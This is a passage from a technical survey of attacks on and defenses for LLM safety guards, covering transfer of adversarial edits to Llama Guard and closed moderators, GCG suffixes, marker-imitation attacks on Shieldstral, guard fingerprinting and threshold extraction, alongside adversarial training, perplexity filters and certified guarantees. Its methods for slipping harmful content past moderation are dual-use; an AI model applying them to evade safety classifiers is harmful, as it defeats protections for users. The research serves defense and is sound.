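*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* tested whether attacks on much smaller models transfer to Llama Guard 2. The researchers trained four toxicity classifiers, one for each combination of two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, and two datasets, Jigsaw and ToxiGen. Jigsaw contains comments written by people, and ToxiGen contains machine-written statements about minority groups. The researchers swapped words in a text until a classifier misclassified it, then ran the edited text through Llama Guard 2.

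All of these edits had already succeeded against their source model, so the raw and normalized rates are the same. The table gives the share of Llama Guard 2's correct verdicts that became wrong.

| Source and dataset | All texts | Toxic texts only |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, ToxiGen | 14.6% | 42.2% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 8.3% | 30.8% |
| BERT, Jigsaw | 3.1% | 26.3% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 1.8% | 18.9% |

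The last column is the better measure of evasion because the other also counts harmless texts that the guard began to flag. By this measure, 31% to 42% of the toxic ToxiGen texts that Llama Guard 2 had caught got past it after editing, compared with 19% to 26% for Jigsaw.

The Jigsaw figures are based on very few texts. Before any edits, Llama Guard 2 caught only about 6.5% of the 583 toxic Jigsaw comments in the test data, or about 38 at most. If the edits changed 10 of 38 verdicts, which would give the 26.3% in the table, the 95% interval would be 15% to 42%. The difference between the two datasets could therefore be partly due to chance.

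The paper attributes the low Jigsaw rates to policy, because Llama Guard 2's categories cover hatred toward groups but not ordinary rudeness. This explains why the guard missed so many comments, but it does not make the guard safer. About 94% of the toxic Jigsaw comments passed unedited, so an attacker rarely needed to change them. A transfer rate near zero can therefore mean either that the target resists the attack or that it already misses nearly everything.

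Attacking Llama Guard 2 directly, using its own gradients, worked much better. The researchers reported success on 80% of 2,000 ToxiGen texts, compared with 8% to 15% for edits from the small classifiers. But the guard was right on only about 69% of ToxiGen texts before the attack, so the 80% must include some it had already misclassified, and the real gap is somewhat smaller.

The small classifiers differ from Llama Guard 2 in size, architecture, tokenizer and training, which should make transfer difficult. Attacks optimized on a more similar classifier might transfer better. However, random word swaps would also have changed some verdicts, and they were not tested, so it is unclear how much of the 31% to 42% came from the optimization.

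### Rewritten text and closed chat models

Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarmBench*, tested whether rewrites tuned on one closed model would get past another. They used GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are general chat models that they instructed to moderate, rather than dedicated moderation endpoints.

The test data were 5,002 posts from Chinese online platforms, including spam, advertising, gambling, pornography and abuse. The posts had got past the platforms' moderation before users reported them. A language model rewrote groups of similar posts, using the moderator's verdicts and reasons to improve its approach over 12 rounds. A rewrite counted as a success if it passed the moderator and an automated check found that the harmful meaning was still recognizable.

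For each source model, the researchers submitted 1,000 of the final rewrites, unchanged, to the other two models. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, shows the increase in the target's miss rate divided by the increase in the source's.

| Source | Target | Target's misses before rewriting | Success on source | Success on target | Normalized rate | Share of the increase kept |
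|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 36.2% | 76.6% | 50.3% | 65.7% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini | 37.1% | 76.6% | 55.4% | 72.3% | 41% |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 72.3% | 48.7% | 67.4% | 47% |
| Claude | Gemini | 37.1% | 72.3% | 52.9% | 73.2% | 44% |
| Gemini | GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 75.0% | 52.8% | 70.4% | 56% |
| Gemini | Claude | 36.2% | 75.0% | 52.5% | 70.0% | 43% |

The rewrites kept 66% to 73% of their success on the target models. But this normalized rate includes posts the targets missed before rewriting, and each target already missed about a third of the originals. Rewriting for another model raised a target's miss rate by 14 to 21 points, between a third and a little over half of the increase on the source model. These last figures are approximate because the miss rates before rewriting come from all 5,002 posts, while the transfer results come from samples of 1,000.

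The normalized rate is also an upper limit on the share of successful rewrites that carried over. Of the 1,000 rewrites tuned on GPT-5.5, 766 succeeded there and 554 succeeded on Gemini. If all 554 were among the 766, 72% carried over. If the 554 instead included all 234 rewrites that failed on GPT-5.5, only 320 of the 766 carried over, or 42%. The true share is probably closer to 72%, since a rewrite that failed because it lost its meaning would fail on any target.

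The automated check on meaning probably makes all the success rates too low. When people reviewed 438 rewrites that had passed a moderator, they judged as harmful 84% of those the check had accepted and 77% of those it had rejected.

Several features of the test favored transfer. The rewrites were meant to be readable, so they did not depend on one model's tokenizer. The search selected approaches that worked across a whole group of posts, which discouraged edits that exploited a single odd case. All three models also received the same moderation instructions, including a rule for advertising to pass a text when the evidence was insufficient. An endpoint with its own policy could respond differently.

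The result shows that closed models can share weaknesses even when different companies train them. Jian and colleagues also attacked small open models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, with success rates of about 90%, but they tested transfer only among the three closed models, so the result does not show that attacks transfer from an open model to a closed one.

### Images and the filters of commercial editors

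The strongest recent evidence that attacks transfer from open models to closed filters comes from images. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) aims to protect people's photos from unwanted AI editing. It slightly alters each photo so that an image editor's safety filter wrongly classifies it as unsafe and the editor refuses to change it. Like the attack in Shi and colleagues' study, this technique forces false alarms, but here they benefit the photo's owner.

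One study tested two sets of images on three commercial editors: OpenAI's GPT-Image, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. For the first set, the researchers used a black-box search to raise the score that OpenAI's public moderation endpoint gave each image. For the second, they used gradients from eight open models, most of them general image encoders and one of them ShieldGemma 2, Google's open image guard. The table gives the share of images that each editor refused.

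| Images optimized on | GPT-Image | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public moderation endpoint | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Eight open models | 100.0% | 88.5% | 94.0% |

Images tuned on OpenAI's public moderation endpoint rarely triggered refusals even from OpenAI's own image editor. Nasery and colleagues explain that the endpoint is a different model from the filter inside GPT-Image, so a high score on the endpoint does not guarantee that the filter will refuse the image. An attack or defense that works on a provider's public endpoint therefore may not work on the provider's other products.

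The comparison does not show that open models are generally better sources than a closed endpoint. The search on the endpoint had no gradients and ran for 500 steps, while the search on the open models ran for 5,000. The images from the endpoint search may have transferred poorly because the search had not raised the endpoint's own score far enough. Without the search's success rate on the endpoint, a normalized rate cannot be calculated.

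As expected, the attack transferred better when it used more source models. In a test with 48 photos and a smaller limit on visible changes, Nasery and colleagues found that going from four open models to eight raised the refusal rate from 77% to 90% on GPT-Image, from 58% to 69% on Gemini and from 52% to 75% on Grok. Shi and colleagues optimized each image against a single guard, which may explain why they found so little transfer.

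How well the attack transferred also depended on the type of harm. When the researchers made the same 48 photos resemble violent content instead of sexual content, under the same limit, refusals fell from 69% to 2% on Gemini and from 90% to 33% on GPT-Image, but only from 75% to 62% on Grok.

These results concern false alarms, and evasion may be harder. Nasery and colleagues point out that providers have reasons to accept some unnecessary refusals to avoid producing harmful images, so it may take little to make a filter refuse. They also cite a concurrent study that used a similar collection of open models to get images past commercial moderation, which suggests evasion can transfer too.

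An image can also evade a closed filter without any optimization. Alecci and colleagues submitted 1,000 pornographic images to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google, then made simple edits to the images each service flagged. The most effective of three fixed color edits changed 44% of Amazon's verdicts, 8% of OpenAI's and 6% of Google's. Random noise, with a cap on how much it could alter the image, changed 30% to 46% of verdicts, which provides a baseline for judging optimized images.

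### Stand-ins trained on an endpoint's answers

An attacker who has no suitable open guard can train a surrogate model on the endpoint's answers and optimize against the surrogate, as Jain and colleagues did with Perspective. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) reports that a surrogate costing under $85 matched more than 92% of a commercial guardrail's rule decisions.

Training a substitute classifier on the endpoint's answers should remove much of the policy difference that limits transfer from other source models. It also weakens the protection a private model gets from having no related open-weight model. The substitute's base model and tokenizer would usually still differ from the endpoint's.

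High agreement between a stand-in model and a closed endpoint does not guarantee that attacks will transfer. If the endpoint labels 90% of the test texts safe, a stand-in that labels everything safe agrees with it on 90% of them. Even a good stand-in may agree with the endpoint on ordinary text and differ on unusual text. An attack searches for inputs that the stand-in misclassifies, and the endpoint will classify some of those inputs correctly. To find out how well attacks transfer, a tester has to optimize texts against the stand-in and submit them to the endpoint.

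Training a stand-in model on verdicts alone should take more queries than training it on scores, because each verdict carries less information. An update to the endpoint can make the stand-in less accurate, but an attacker can afford to replace it if a new one costs less than $100.

### The missing test on text endpoints

None of these studies optimized text against Llama Guard or a similar open guard and then submitted it to the text endpoints of OpenAI, Microsoft or Google. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*. They found that word rankings from an open detector mostly gave small gains against Azure Prompt Shield, a Microsoft service that looks for attempts to manipulate a chatbot. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) report a 33% success rate for an attack they prepared without access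 to the target, but the target was a set of safeguards they had built from open models.

Readable rewrites are likely to keep part of their effect against closed text endpoints, because they did so between three closed models from different makers. The interpretability study of BERT classifiers supports this, since some of its readable texts also fooled NemoGuard. Private weights alone are unlikely to prevent transfer, because images optimized on open models worked well against commercial editors.

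The success of a GCG suffix is much harder to predict, because the JRC study optimized and tested its suffixes on the same guards. On an endpoint with a different tokenizer and base model, the success rate could be far below that study's 96% average for four tokens, but it would also be a mistake to assume it is zero.

A fairly simple direct test would be to take harmful prompts that both an open guard and an endpoint flag, optimize suffixes and rewrites against the open guard, and submit the results to the endpoint. Researchers would still need the usual controls, which are random edits and human checks for harm. Reporting each prompt's result on both models would show how many successful edits carried over, which a normalized rate alone cannot show.

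The researchers would also have to record the date of the test and repeat it. Nasery and colleagues saw their success rate on Grok change considerably between early and mid-June 2026, and they suspect unannounced updates by xAI caused the change.

Even a very low transfer rate would protect a closed endpoint only against attackers who prepare their texts on other models. An attacker who can query the endpoint repeatedly may not need an open guard, as *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* found with OpenAI's moderation endpoint.

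## Training and deploying guards that are harder to fool

A developer can train a guard on adversarial examples or add other checks around it. Either step usually stops many of the attacks the developer had in mind. Judging the result also requires testing the new version against an attack designed for it and measuring how much more harmless text it blocks.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a guard's weights to reduce its average error on labeled texts. Adversarial training reduces the error on the worst version of each text that an attacker could produce. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, write the goal as a min-max problem:

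min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in B(x) of loss(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here θ are the weights, f_θ is the guard, and x is a text with the correct label y. B(x) is the set of all versions of x that the attacker may produce, for example by adding up to ten tokens. The inner "max" searches for the version that causes the largest error, and the outer "min" updates the weights to reduce this error.

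Suppose a harmful text's "unsafe" logit is 3 higher than its "safe" logit, and the inner search finds a string that lowers this gap to −1. A common loss, log(1 + e^(−gap)), then rises from 0.05 to 1.31, so the attacked version influences the next update far more than the original. The update makes that string less effective, but a different string may now lower the gap most, so the developer has to search again.

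In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained classifiers of many sizes on tasks such as recognizing spam. In each round, they ran the GCG attack on the current version, added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. On several tasks, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Performance on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved.

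The training used only suffixes, and no model's protection extended reliably to strings at the start of the text. When the developer doubled the computation used for training, an attacker could also keep the same success rate by less than doubling the computation used for the attack. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so it might eventually disappear.

### Perturbing embeddings instead of tokens

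GCG's inner search takes a lot of compute because it needs many test runs, and adversarial training repeats that search for many texts as the weights change. Altering the embeddings, or the values in a later layer, takes less compute because projected gradient descent can follow the gradient there directly. The altered values usually match no real text, but this doesn't matter because the developer needs them only for training.

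He and colleagues compared these methods on a classifier of movie reviews built on Llama 3.1 8B. They ran GCG on each finished classifier.

| What the inner search changed | Computation per training step (trillion operations) | GCG success | Accuracy on ordinary reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | – | 97% | 98% |
| Tokens | 3,750 | 58% | 100% |
| Embeddings | 185 | 8% | 98% |
| Values in a middle layer | 167 | 2% | 95% |
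| The same, using a cut-down copy of the model | 140 | 15% | 98% |

Changing values in a middle layer gave much better protection than the token search and took less than a twentieth of the computation, though the token search might have improved with more rounds. On a smaller Qwen model, GCG succeeded 35% of the time whether the model was trained on embeddings or on tokens.

Testing with one attack is not enough. GCG fooled the Qwen model trained with the cut-down copy on 26% of reviews, while repeatedly trying random suffixes fooled it on 38%. All these results come from simple classification tasks. Judging harm is more difficult, so the loss in accuracy may not be as small for a guard.

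### Gamma-Guard

Lv and colleagues applied adversarial training to Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 8B without changing the original weights. Their method, Gamma-Guard, inserts adapters, which are small trainable networks. The first adapter corrects the embeddings:

new x = x + γΔ(x)

Here x is the embeddings, Δ(x) is a learned correction and γ sets its strength. Training starts with γ at or near zero, so the guard initially behaves as before. Other adapters adjust the attention in some of the later layers. Together they increase the number of parameters by less than 0.1% and the response time by about 2%.

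The headline result is a rise in accuracy under attack from at most 5% to about 95%, though the detailed figures are slightly weaker. Averaged over 12 attacks, Llama Guard 3's accuracy rose from 3% to 94% on BeaverTails, from 2% to 92% on XSTest and from 22% to 87% on AdvBench.

On unattacked text, its accuracy fell from 100% to 92% on each benchmark. The starting figure was so high because the researchers used only texts that Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and a human check all labeled the same way. These were clear cases, so the loss could be larger on borderline text. With 100 texts per benchmark, the true error rate could be from about 4% to 15%.

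Lv and colleagues do not separate the eight errors into false alarms and missed harmful texts. If half of the 100 texts were harmless and all eight errors were false alarms, the false positive rate would be 16%, which few services could accept. On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, the errors are more likely to be missed detections.

The first adapter caused most of the drop in accuracy on ordinary text. On BeaverTails, correcting only the embeddings gave 72% accuracy under GCG and 94% on ordinary text. Adding an attention adapter at every fifth layer raised accuracy under GCG to 94% and lowered accuracy on ordinary text to 92%.

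The researchers do not report rerunning the attacks on the adapted guard, so the 95% may apply only to strings found by attacking the original guard. Suppose a string lowers a text's gap from 3 to −1 on the original guard, and the adapters bring it back up to 2. The adapted guard now catches that string, but a new search might find another one that lowers the gap to −1. An attacker with the new weights could run that search, because gradients pass through the adapters as they do through the rest of the model.

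If the researchers reused the old strings, the 95% measures how well Gamma-Guard handles attacks prepared on the original guard, which would be useful to a company that keeps its adapted guard private. If they optimized new strings against Gamma-Guard, the result would be remarkable, since very few guards have withstood GCG run on their own weights. The paper gives too little evidence to conclude that Gamma-Guard can withstand such an attack. The 300 attacked training examples also came from the same three benchmarks and broad types of attack as the test.

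### Guards that judge the wrong text

Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, tested a trained guard on both a fixed set of attacks and attacks that adapted to it. The main model was Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter guard from Mistral AI. Its input combines the developer's instructions with the text it must judge, and only ordinary words mark where each part begins. An attacker can add text that imitates those markers and introduces a harmless passage. The guard then often judges that passage instead and labels the whole input safe.

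Kanwat retrained the guard to give the whole text at least the score of its most harmful part:

target = max(original guard's score for the whole text, its highest score for any part)

If the harmful request scores 0.98 alone, the harmless passage scores 0.01, and the two together score 0.02 because of the attack, the target for the combined text is 0.98. For unattacked text, the target is the original guard's score, so verdicts on ordinary text change little.

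In two training runs, the attack success rate fell from 69.4% to between 0.7% and 1.4% on attack types used in training but with new harmless passages, and from 75.0% to between 0.8% and 1.6% on types held out of training. The guard had therefore not just memorized examples. However, Kanwat added this stricter test after seeing a first round of results, and all the sampled attacks put the extra text after the harmful request.

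The table compares the retrained guard with two defenses that need no training. One blocks any text containing strings that look like the guard's markers. The other splits the text at those strings and scores each part. The first column shows results on the held-out attacks, and the other two columns show false alarms.

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless forms, FAQs and similar texts flagged | Harmless texts with imitation markers flagged |
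|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| Blocking marker-like strings | 23.2% | 58.6% | 87.5% |
| Scoring each part | 23.4% | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Retraining | 0.8–1.6% | 5.0% | 0.7% |

Blocking suspicious strings caused far too many false alarms and, like the old normalization filters for toxic comments, missed variants not on its list. Retraining did better on every measure except the last column, which rose slightly. The false positive rate on ordinary harmless text fell from 5.9% to between 5.2% and 5.3% after retraining, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest loss of accuracy.

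The result was very different when the attacker could adapt. A search guided by the retrained guard's score got 47 of 50 harmful requests past it, and GCG succeeded on all 20 requests it was run on. Most of the successful searches put the added text before the request, which only 162 of the 10,000 attacked training examples had done. Howe and colleagues had found the same weakness after training on suffixes.

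The search also succeeded on 26 of the 47 requests using ordinary harmless text without imitation markers, so fixing the confusion over markers would not have been enough. Adding special boundary tokens that a user cannot type reduced the search's successes to 34 of 50. That figure comes from a single training run, and Kanwat did not test GCG on this version.

All of these rates count only requests that the guard flagged without an attack. On ordinary test data, Shieldstral detected 47% of harmful texts, and retraining barely changed that figure.

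A second method, which trained the guard on the correct labels instead of the original guard's scores, raised this share to between 83% and 85%. It also raised the share of harmless texts wrongly flagged from 5.9% to between 12.6% and 14.9%. This version flagged only about 8% of texts in which the harm came after the imitation, apparently because it had learned to ignore whatever followed the fake markers.

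The increase in false alarms also varied between guards. Retraining Llama Guard 3 1B toward the highest part score cut the success rate of held-out attacks from 82.0% to 2.5%, but raised the false alarm rate on harmless texts with imitation markers from 2.4% to 22.5%. On Qwen3Guard 0.6B, that false alarm rate rose from 10.5% to 25.9%. Few ordinary users write such text, so a chatbot might tolerate these false alarms better than a service that screens technical documents.

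A limited search found no guard released in 2026 whose makers report training it against gradient attacks on its own verdict. *SelfGrader* (2026) presents a guard that gives prompts a numerical score, and reports that suffixes optimized against the guard never got a harmful prompt through. Those suffixes were optimized using random changes, not gradients, so a white-box attack might still succeed. Granite Guardian's training data did include GCG suffixes, but these had been optimized against chat models.

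### Screening both prompts and responses

Meta's recommendations for Llama Guard 3 Vision include adversarial training, screening both prompts and responses, and filtering improbable text. Screening both makes an attack harder because one input has to defeat two checks. In Meta's test, the response check was harder to fool than the prompt check.

The drawback of screening both prompts and responses is that a service blocks a harmless conversation if either check raises a false alarm. At the false positive rates Meta measured (5.2% for prompts and 1.6% for responses), the service would block between 52 and 68 of every 1,000 harmless conversations, depending on how often both checks wrongly flag the same conversation.

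Adding a response check to a service that already screens prompts would cause at most 16 more of these false alarms, whereas adding a prompt check to a service that already screens responses would cause 36 to 52 more. On these figures, the response check adds protection with fewer extra false alarms. Using both checks also gives an attacker who wants to cause false alarms two targets.

For image attacks, Chi and colleagues also suggest limiting the use of images in safety-critical applications or adding a guard that reads only text. An altered image cannot influence a text-only guard, but such a guard will miss any request whose harmful part appears only in the image.

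### Filtering improbable text

GCG suffixes often look like random strings, so a filter can look for text that a language model finds improbable. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

where N is the number of tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. The filter blocks any text above a chosen limit.

A short suffix can be hard to detect this way because perplexity is averaged over all the tokens. Suppose a 20-token request has a perplexity of 10 and each suffix token has a probability of 1 in 50,000. Adding four such tokens raises the perplexity to about 41, but adding one raises it only to 15. If the request has 200 tokens, four suffix tokens raise it only to about 12.

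A lower limit would catch more suffixes but also more harmless text with typos, code or unusual names. Scoring short stretches separately would make a suffix easier to detect, but one odd phrase could then block a long, harmless prompt.

An attacker can also search for a string that is both effective and probable under a language model. Chi and colleagues recommend perplexity filters against GCG but warn that a more sophisticated attack can likely circumvent them. Howe and colleagues confirmed this on a sample of texts with an attack that chooses its tokens from a language model's suggestions.

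In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) protected a Llama 3 chat model with a perplexity filter and attacked it. With the same search budget, the attack succeeded on 8% of prompts when the search ignored the filter and on 88% when it took the filter into account. A test that ignores the filter can therefore greatly overstate how well it works. A perplexity filter can stop attackers who reuse published suffixes, but it offers little protection against someone who knows it is there. It also doesn't stop euphemisms or other harmful requests in ordinary prose.

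### Guarantees and their limits

Even a thorough attack can miss an input that would fool the guard. Some researchers therefore try to prove that no change within a stated limit can alter a verdict. Randomized smoothing, one such method, runs a guard on many randomly altered copies of a text and averages the verdicts.

A simple version hides each token with probability m. Let g be the share of copies that the guard flags. If an attacker replaces d tokens, all of the replacements are hidden in a share mᵈ of the copies, and those copies look the same as they would without the attack. Therefore

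g(attacked text) ≥ g(original text) − (1 − mᵈ)

Suppose m is 0.9 and the guard flags 95% of the copies of a harmful text. After five replacements, it must still flag at least 54%, so a majority vote still gives "unsafe". After six, the lower limit falls to 48%, which no longer guarantees a majority. If m is only 0.5, a single replacement removes the guarantee. A strong guarantee therefore requires hiding most of the text, which makes it harder for the guard to distinguish harmful from harmless content. The guard must also run many times per text.

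Chen and colleagues calculated tighter limits for chat models acting as safety detectors. Using copies of a harmful prompt with randomly replaced tokens, they certified a GPT-4o detector against an average of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in the prompt. A Llama 3 8B detector reached an average of 6.41 when the attacker could change only a suffix. This is more than the four tokens that defeated almost every guard in Bassani and Sanchez's study, but well below the 20 tokens GCG attacks often use.

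A guarantee of this kind covers missed harm but not false alarms. A guard that flags everything would have a perfect guarantee, because no change to the text could make it output "safe". Replacing a few words can also turn a harmful request into a harmless one, so a guard certified to flag every text within six replacements of a harmful request would have to flag some harmless texts too.

Randomness can also make a defense look stronger than it is. Several randomized defenses appeared more than 60% robust to 20-token suffixes under the strongest attack Chen and colleagues tried. They attribute this to the difficulty of searching through random noise, since a suffix that long should be enough to change how a detector classifies the request.

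*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) offers a weaker guarantee for SmoothLLM, a defense that randomly changes characters in prompts to protect a chat model. The guarantee assumes that once at least k characters of a suffix have changed, the jailbreak works with probability at most ε. Developers estimate ε from known attacks, so an attacker who finds a suffix that withstands these changes better could invalidate the guarantee.

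Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, instead checked the final step of three toxicity classifiers they had trained. This step multiplies each of the model's last internal values by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. The researchers drew a box around the internal values of known harmful texts and calculated the lowest total possible inside it:

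lowest total = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

where wᵢ is a weight, lᵢ and uᵢ are the box's limits for that value, and b is a constant. If the lowest total is above the threshold, the classifier flags everything in the box.

Every box Kezins and colleagues tested contained points that the classifier would label safe, but this does not prove that any text produces those points. Suppose the weights are 2 and −1, b is zero, and two harmful texts have internal values of (1, 0) and (3, 4). Both have a total of 2. The box around them also includes (1, 4), whose total is −2, but perhaps no text has those values. The researchers could not convert such points back into text. For the classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B, a single box contained only 23% of new harmful texts, so even a successful proof would not have covered most of them.

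They also calculated a less strict, probabilistic guarantee. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, its coverage was 90% for the GPT-2 classifier, 80% for the Llama one and 55% for the BERT one. BERT's coverage reached 100% only at a threshold low enough to catch every harmful text in the evaluation set, and a threshold that low would also tend to flag more harmless text.

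## Whether publishing a guard's weights weakens its protection

When a developer publishes a guard, an attacker can look for its errors on a private copy, and a company running the same guard may have the same errors. This suggests that a guard protects less well once its weights are public. The argument has four steps:

1. The weights let an attacker compute gradients, which make errors cheap to find.
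2. The attacker can search on a private machine, without rate limits, logs or bans.
3. Many companies run the published guard unchanged.
4. An error found on the private copy will therefore also work against those companies.

Each step is at least partly true. How much protection a service loses depends on how it uses the guard and what it would have used instead.

### Cheaper and quieter searches

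In the JRC study, four tokens chosen with gradients got an average of 96% of harmful prompts past the guards, compared with 42% for the best of six fixed disguises, which don't require the weights. Keeping the weights private would therefore have left much of the weakness in place. The 54-point gap probably overstates how much the weights help an attacker, since one without them could also run a longer search using the guards' scores or verdicts.

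The second step matters most when a search needs many attempts. Suppose an attacker has to test 20,000 versions of a harmful request. On a service that allows 60 requests an hour, this would take about 14 days and leave 20,000 similar requests in the logs. Testing on a private copy of the guard leaves no requests in the service's logs.

Closed services don't always use their ability to monitor and limit queries. An attacker with several accounts can get around a simple rate limit. A moderation endpoint also routinely receives harmful text from the companies that use it, so an attacker's queries stand out only if the operator looks for large numbers of near-identical texts. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, imitated three commercial guardrails through queries alone, but they acknowledge that an operator could audit queries and refuse service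 to suspicious users.

A closed endpoint is also easier to fix. Its operator can update the model for every customer at once, whereas the developer of an open guard cannot recall old copies and has to rely on each company to install the new version. Attackers can also download the new version and search for inputs that evade it.

### How many services run the published model

Download counts are the best available evidence of whether deployed AI systems rely on Llama Guard. Bassani and Sanchez report that, as of February 1, 2025, Meta's Llama Guard series accounted for 87% of guard downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Llama Guard 3 8B alone had about 1.26 million downloads, or 56% of the total. Bassani and Sanchez infer that several deployed systems rely on Llama Guard.

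The inference is reasonable, but the percentages are less informative than they appear because they seem to leave out WildGuard and every other guard outside the study. Both match the totals for the 13 guards tested, which add up to about 2.25 million downloads. The count also predates Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard.

Download counts can also change quickly. Bassani and Sanchez list 2,343 downloads for Nvidia's Permissive guard. *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives 1,021,359 for the same guard around March 2025, about three times its figure for Llama Guard 3. The two studies may have counted over different periods, or a few automated systems may have downloaded the model repeatedly.

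Download counts don't measure how widely a guard is used, since a researcher may download it for one experiment while a company may download it once and use it to screen millions of conversations. They also don't show whether a company changed the guard afterward. It is plausible that services use a guard as supplied, since that takes the least work, but nobody has published a figure for how many do.

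A company that keeps the original weights can still change the threshold, but it may have little room to make the guard stricter. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 8B using its printed verdicts. The guard flagged 85% of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless cases. In a test of attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads, it flagged 54% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 10% of harmless cases. A stricter threshold would raise these false alarm rates, which many services would already find too high.

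### Finding out which guard a service runs

An attacker also has to know which guard to download. Some companies name their guards in public documentation. If a company doesn't, the attacker may be able to identify the guard from the service's refusals.

Yang and colleagues tested whether they could identify the guard a chatbot uses. They optimized harmless questions so that one candidate guard would flag them, and penalized questions that a separate hate-speech detector also flagged, to make other guards less likely to react. They then submitted the questions to the chatbot. If it refused them about as often as the candidate guard flagged them, they concluded that it was running that guard. To identify a guard that screens responses, they asked the chatbot to repeat each question so that the text would appear in its response.

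They measured the similarity with a match score:

match score = (service's refusal rate / candidate guard's refusal rate)²

with a maximum of 1. A score above 0.5 counted as a match, which means the service had to refuse at least 71% as often as the candidate guard.

The researchers tried to identify four guards: WildGuard and the first three versions of Llama Guard. For each of two chat models, they built one service without a guard and ten with different guards. In every case, the method correctly determined whether each candidate guard was present, for both prompt and response guards. It also worked on 36 combinations of prompt and response screening, some of which used two different guards.

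This was easier than identifying the guard in a commercial service, because the researchers had built the services themselves and knew which guards were possible. They excluded rule-based filters and describe identifying a fully proprietary guard as a harder problem. A filter for improbable text could also interfere with the test by blocking the optimized questions before they reached the guard.

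Hiding which guard a service uses is still weak protection. The identification method needs only about 50 questions, none containing a harmful request, so an attacker could identify the guard without breaking the service's rules. Because there are so few popular guards, an attacker could also skip identification and prepare an adversarial text for each one.

Yang and colleagues also tested Nvidia's Defensive and Permissive guards, which Nvidia had fine-tuned from the published Llama Guard. Questions optimized against the original Llama Guard gave match scores of 1.00 on the service running the Defensive guard and 0.81 on the one running the Permissive guard. A score of 0.81 means the service refused 90% as often as the original guard. Fine-tuning had therefore left most of these errors in place.

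These errors were false alarms, and an input that makes a harmless question look unsafe may still work after fine-tuning more often than one that hides a harmful request. Researchers could test whether a company can protect itself by fine-tuning a public guard if they optimized texts to evade the original Llama Guard and then submitted them to Nvidia's versions.

### How much the service depends on its guard

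Publishing a guard's weights doesn't make the generator less likely to refuse, which limits how much protection a service can lose.

How much a guard's failure can increase harmful responses varies widely between models. In the WildGuard tests on Tulu 2, a total failure of the guard would have raised the share of harmful prompts answered by about 77 percentage points for the version without extra safety training, but by only 1.6 points for the safety-trained version.

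An attacker who optimizes prompts against both models could do more damage, so a company that pairs an open guard with an open generator should not assume the generator's refusal rate on ordinary harmful prompts will hold under attack.

### What a guard has for a key

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key, a small piece of information, stays secret. People who favor open security tools often cite this principle, because a system that is safe only while its design is secret fails as soon as the design leaks.

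Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, apply the principle to classifiers. They recommend that researchers assume an attacker knows everything about a defense except a limited secret. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. For example, they accept new random numbers generated for each input, but reject a fixed random vector added to a model's output, because an attacker could find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

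A published guard has no obvious equivalent of a cipher's key. The table shows the results of the two tests for each thing a company could keep secret.

| Possible secret | How easily the company can replace it | What an attacker can learn through queries |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Immediately | Its approximate value, after a few queries |
| Wording of the policy | In minutes, but accuracy needs retesting | Roughly what it forbids |
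| Privately fine-tuned weights | With another training run | Enough to train an approximate copy |
| Fresh randomness for each text | Automatically | Its average effect, but not the next draw |

An attacker who has the same guard can work out the score at which a service blocks text. The attacker uses a private copy to find texts with known scores, submits one that scores 0.5, and sees whether the service blocks it. The next text is chosen from the middle of the remaining range, so each result halves the range of possible thresholds. About seven texts are enough to find the threshold to within 0.01, provided the attacker can tell the guard's refusals from those of the model it protects. The attacker may not need to know the threshold, since a longer search on the private copy can lower an attack's score further and leave a margin for error.

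The policy is a better candidate, especially for gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI designed to let developers revise their policies without retraining. A company could also change the wording regularly to disrupt attacks prepared for an older version.

A policy can't be random the way a cipher's key is, because it has to describe what the company wants to block, and the company's users usually know roughly what that is. A text optimized under one wording may also work under another. In the JRC study, the researchers gave Mistral two sets of instructions but searched for new suffixes under each, so the results do not show whether a suffix found under one set would have failed under the other.

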